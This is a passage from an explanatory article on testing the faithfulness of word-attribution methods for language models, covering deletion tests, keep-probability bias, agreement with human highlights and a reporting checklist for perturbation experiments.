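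A deletion score needs a comparison with random words. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Delaunay found that deleting the words ranked highest by Kernel SHAP on the log-odds lowered the probability of the original answer by 0.66 on average, against 0.20 for random words. When a typed [MASK] replaced the words instead, the drops were 0.60 and 0.30, so half of the drop for the top-ranked words would have occurred with words chosen at random.

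A softer version of the test uses each word's weight as the chance of keeping that word. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this version can reward high weights instead of correct ones. Suppose only the first word of a four-word text matters. One method gives the words weights of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives every word 0.9. The important word is kept 60 percent of the time under the first method and 90 percent under the second. The output therefore changes less on average under the second method, which scores better even though it weights every word equally. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's weights to a power chosen so that both methods keep the same share of words on average. When that share is 30 percent, the important word is kept about 68 percent of the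 time under the first method and 30 percent under the second.

Deletion tests can also fail to detect a problem. Kamp and colleagues found scores near zero for all six methods on their random data, so the test didn't distinguish the plain gradient from the others. But they say they measured the probability of the true label. With random labels, a change to the text should raise that probability about as often as it lowers it, so the average would be near zero for any method.

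### Comparing the weights with human highlights

Agreement with the words people highlight measures plausibility, meaning whether an explanation looks reasonable to a reader, but not faithfulness. In the planted-rule experiments, a person would highlight "wonderful" in a film review, so a method that correctly found "#0" would score lower.

The two kinds of test can also rank methods in opposite orders. In Delaunay's experiment on sentence pairs, 59 percent of leave-one-out's top words matched human highlights, against 56 to 58 percent for the other methods, but leave-one-out had the smallest drop in the deletion test on the same data. The differences in agreement are small, but these results don't support using one test as a substitute for the other.

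Some studies replace the human annotators with language models. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* uses large models' judgements as its reference for plausibility, and separately tests whether the selected sentences influence the output. The LIME-LLM benchmark relied only on agreement with annotations. Human highlights can still help find faults in the model itself. If the word weights are faithful to the model but people disagree with them, the model may be using something it shouldn't.

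### A checklist for published results

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report weights. It covers the output being explained, the units, the baseline, how the method represents missing features, the sampling, the mathematical properties, the uncertainty, a sanity check, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and known weaknesses. The sanity check is to randomise the model's parameters or its training labels and see whether the weights change. An outsider can't do this with a commercial model. The list below is shorter and applies to perturbation experiments on text.

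| What the study should report | What a reader cannot conclude without it |
|---|---|
| Perturbation scheme: the units changed and how | That the weight comes from the word and not from damage to the text |
| Replacement pool, if there is one | That the word is favourable or unfavourable, since the sign can depend on what replaced it |
| Keep probability | That the weight applies to the intact text, or is comparable with one from another study |
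| Response: score, choice or correctness | That a word with no measured effect has no influence on the model |
| Trials: altered texts, repeated answers and original texts | That the highlighted words differ from chance, or that the result holds for other texts |
| Control: harmless edits of a similar size | That the effect comes from the change in meaning and not from editing as such |
| Recovery test: a simulated observer or planted rule | That the procedure could have found an effect of the size in question |

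If the researchers saved every altered text and response, someone else can usually reconstruct the first five items from the files. They can also run a simulated observer on the same texts without calling the language model again. The control edits need new calls, and the model may have changed or disappeared by then, so researchers should include these edits in the original experiment.
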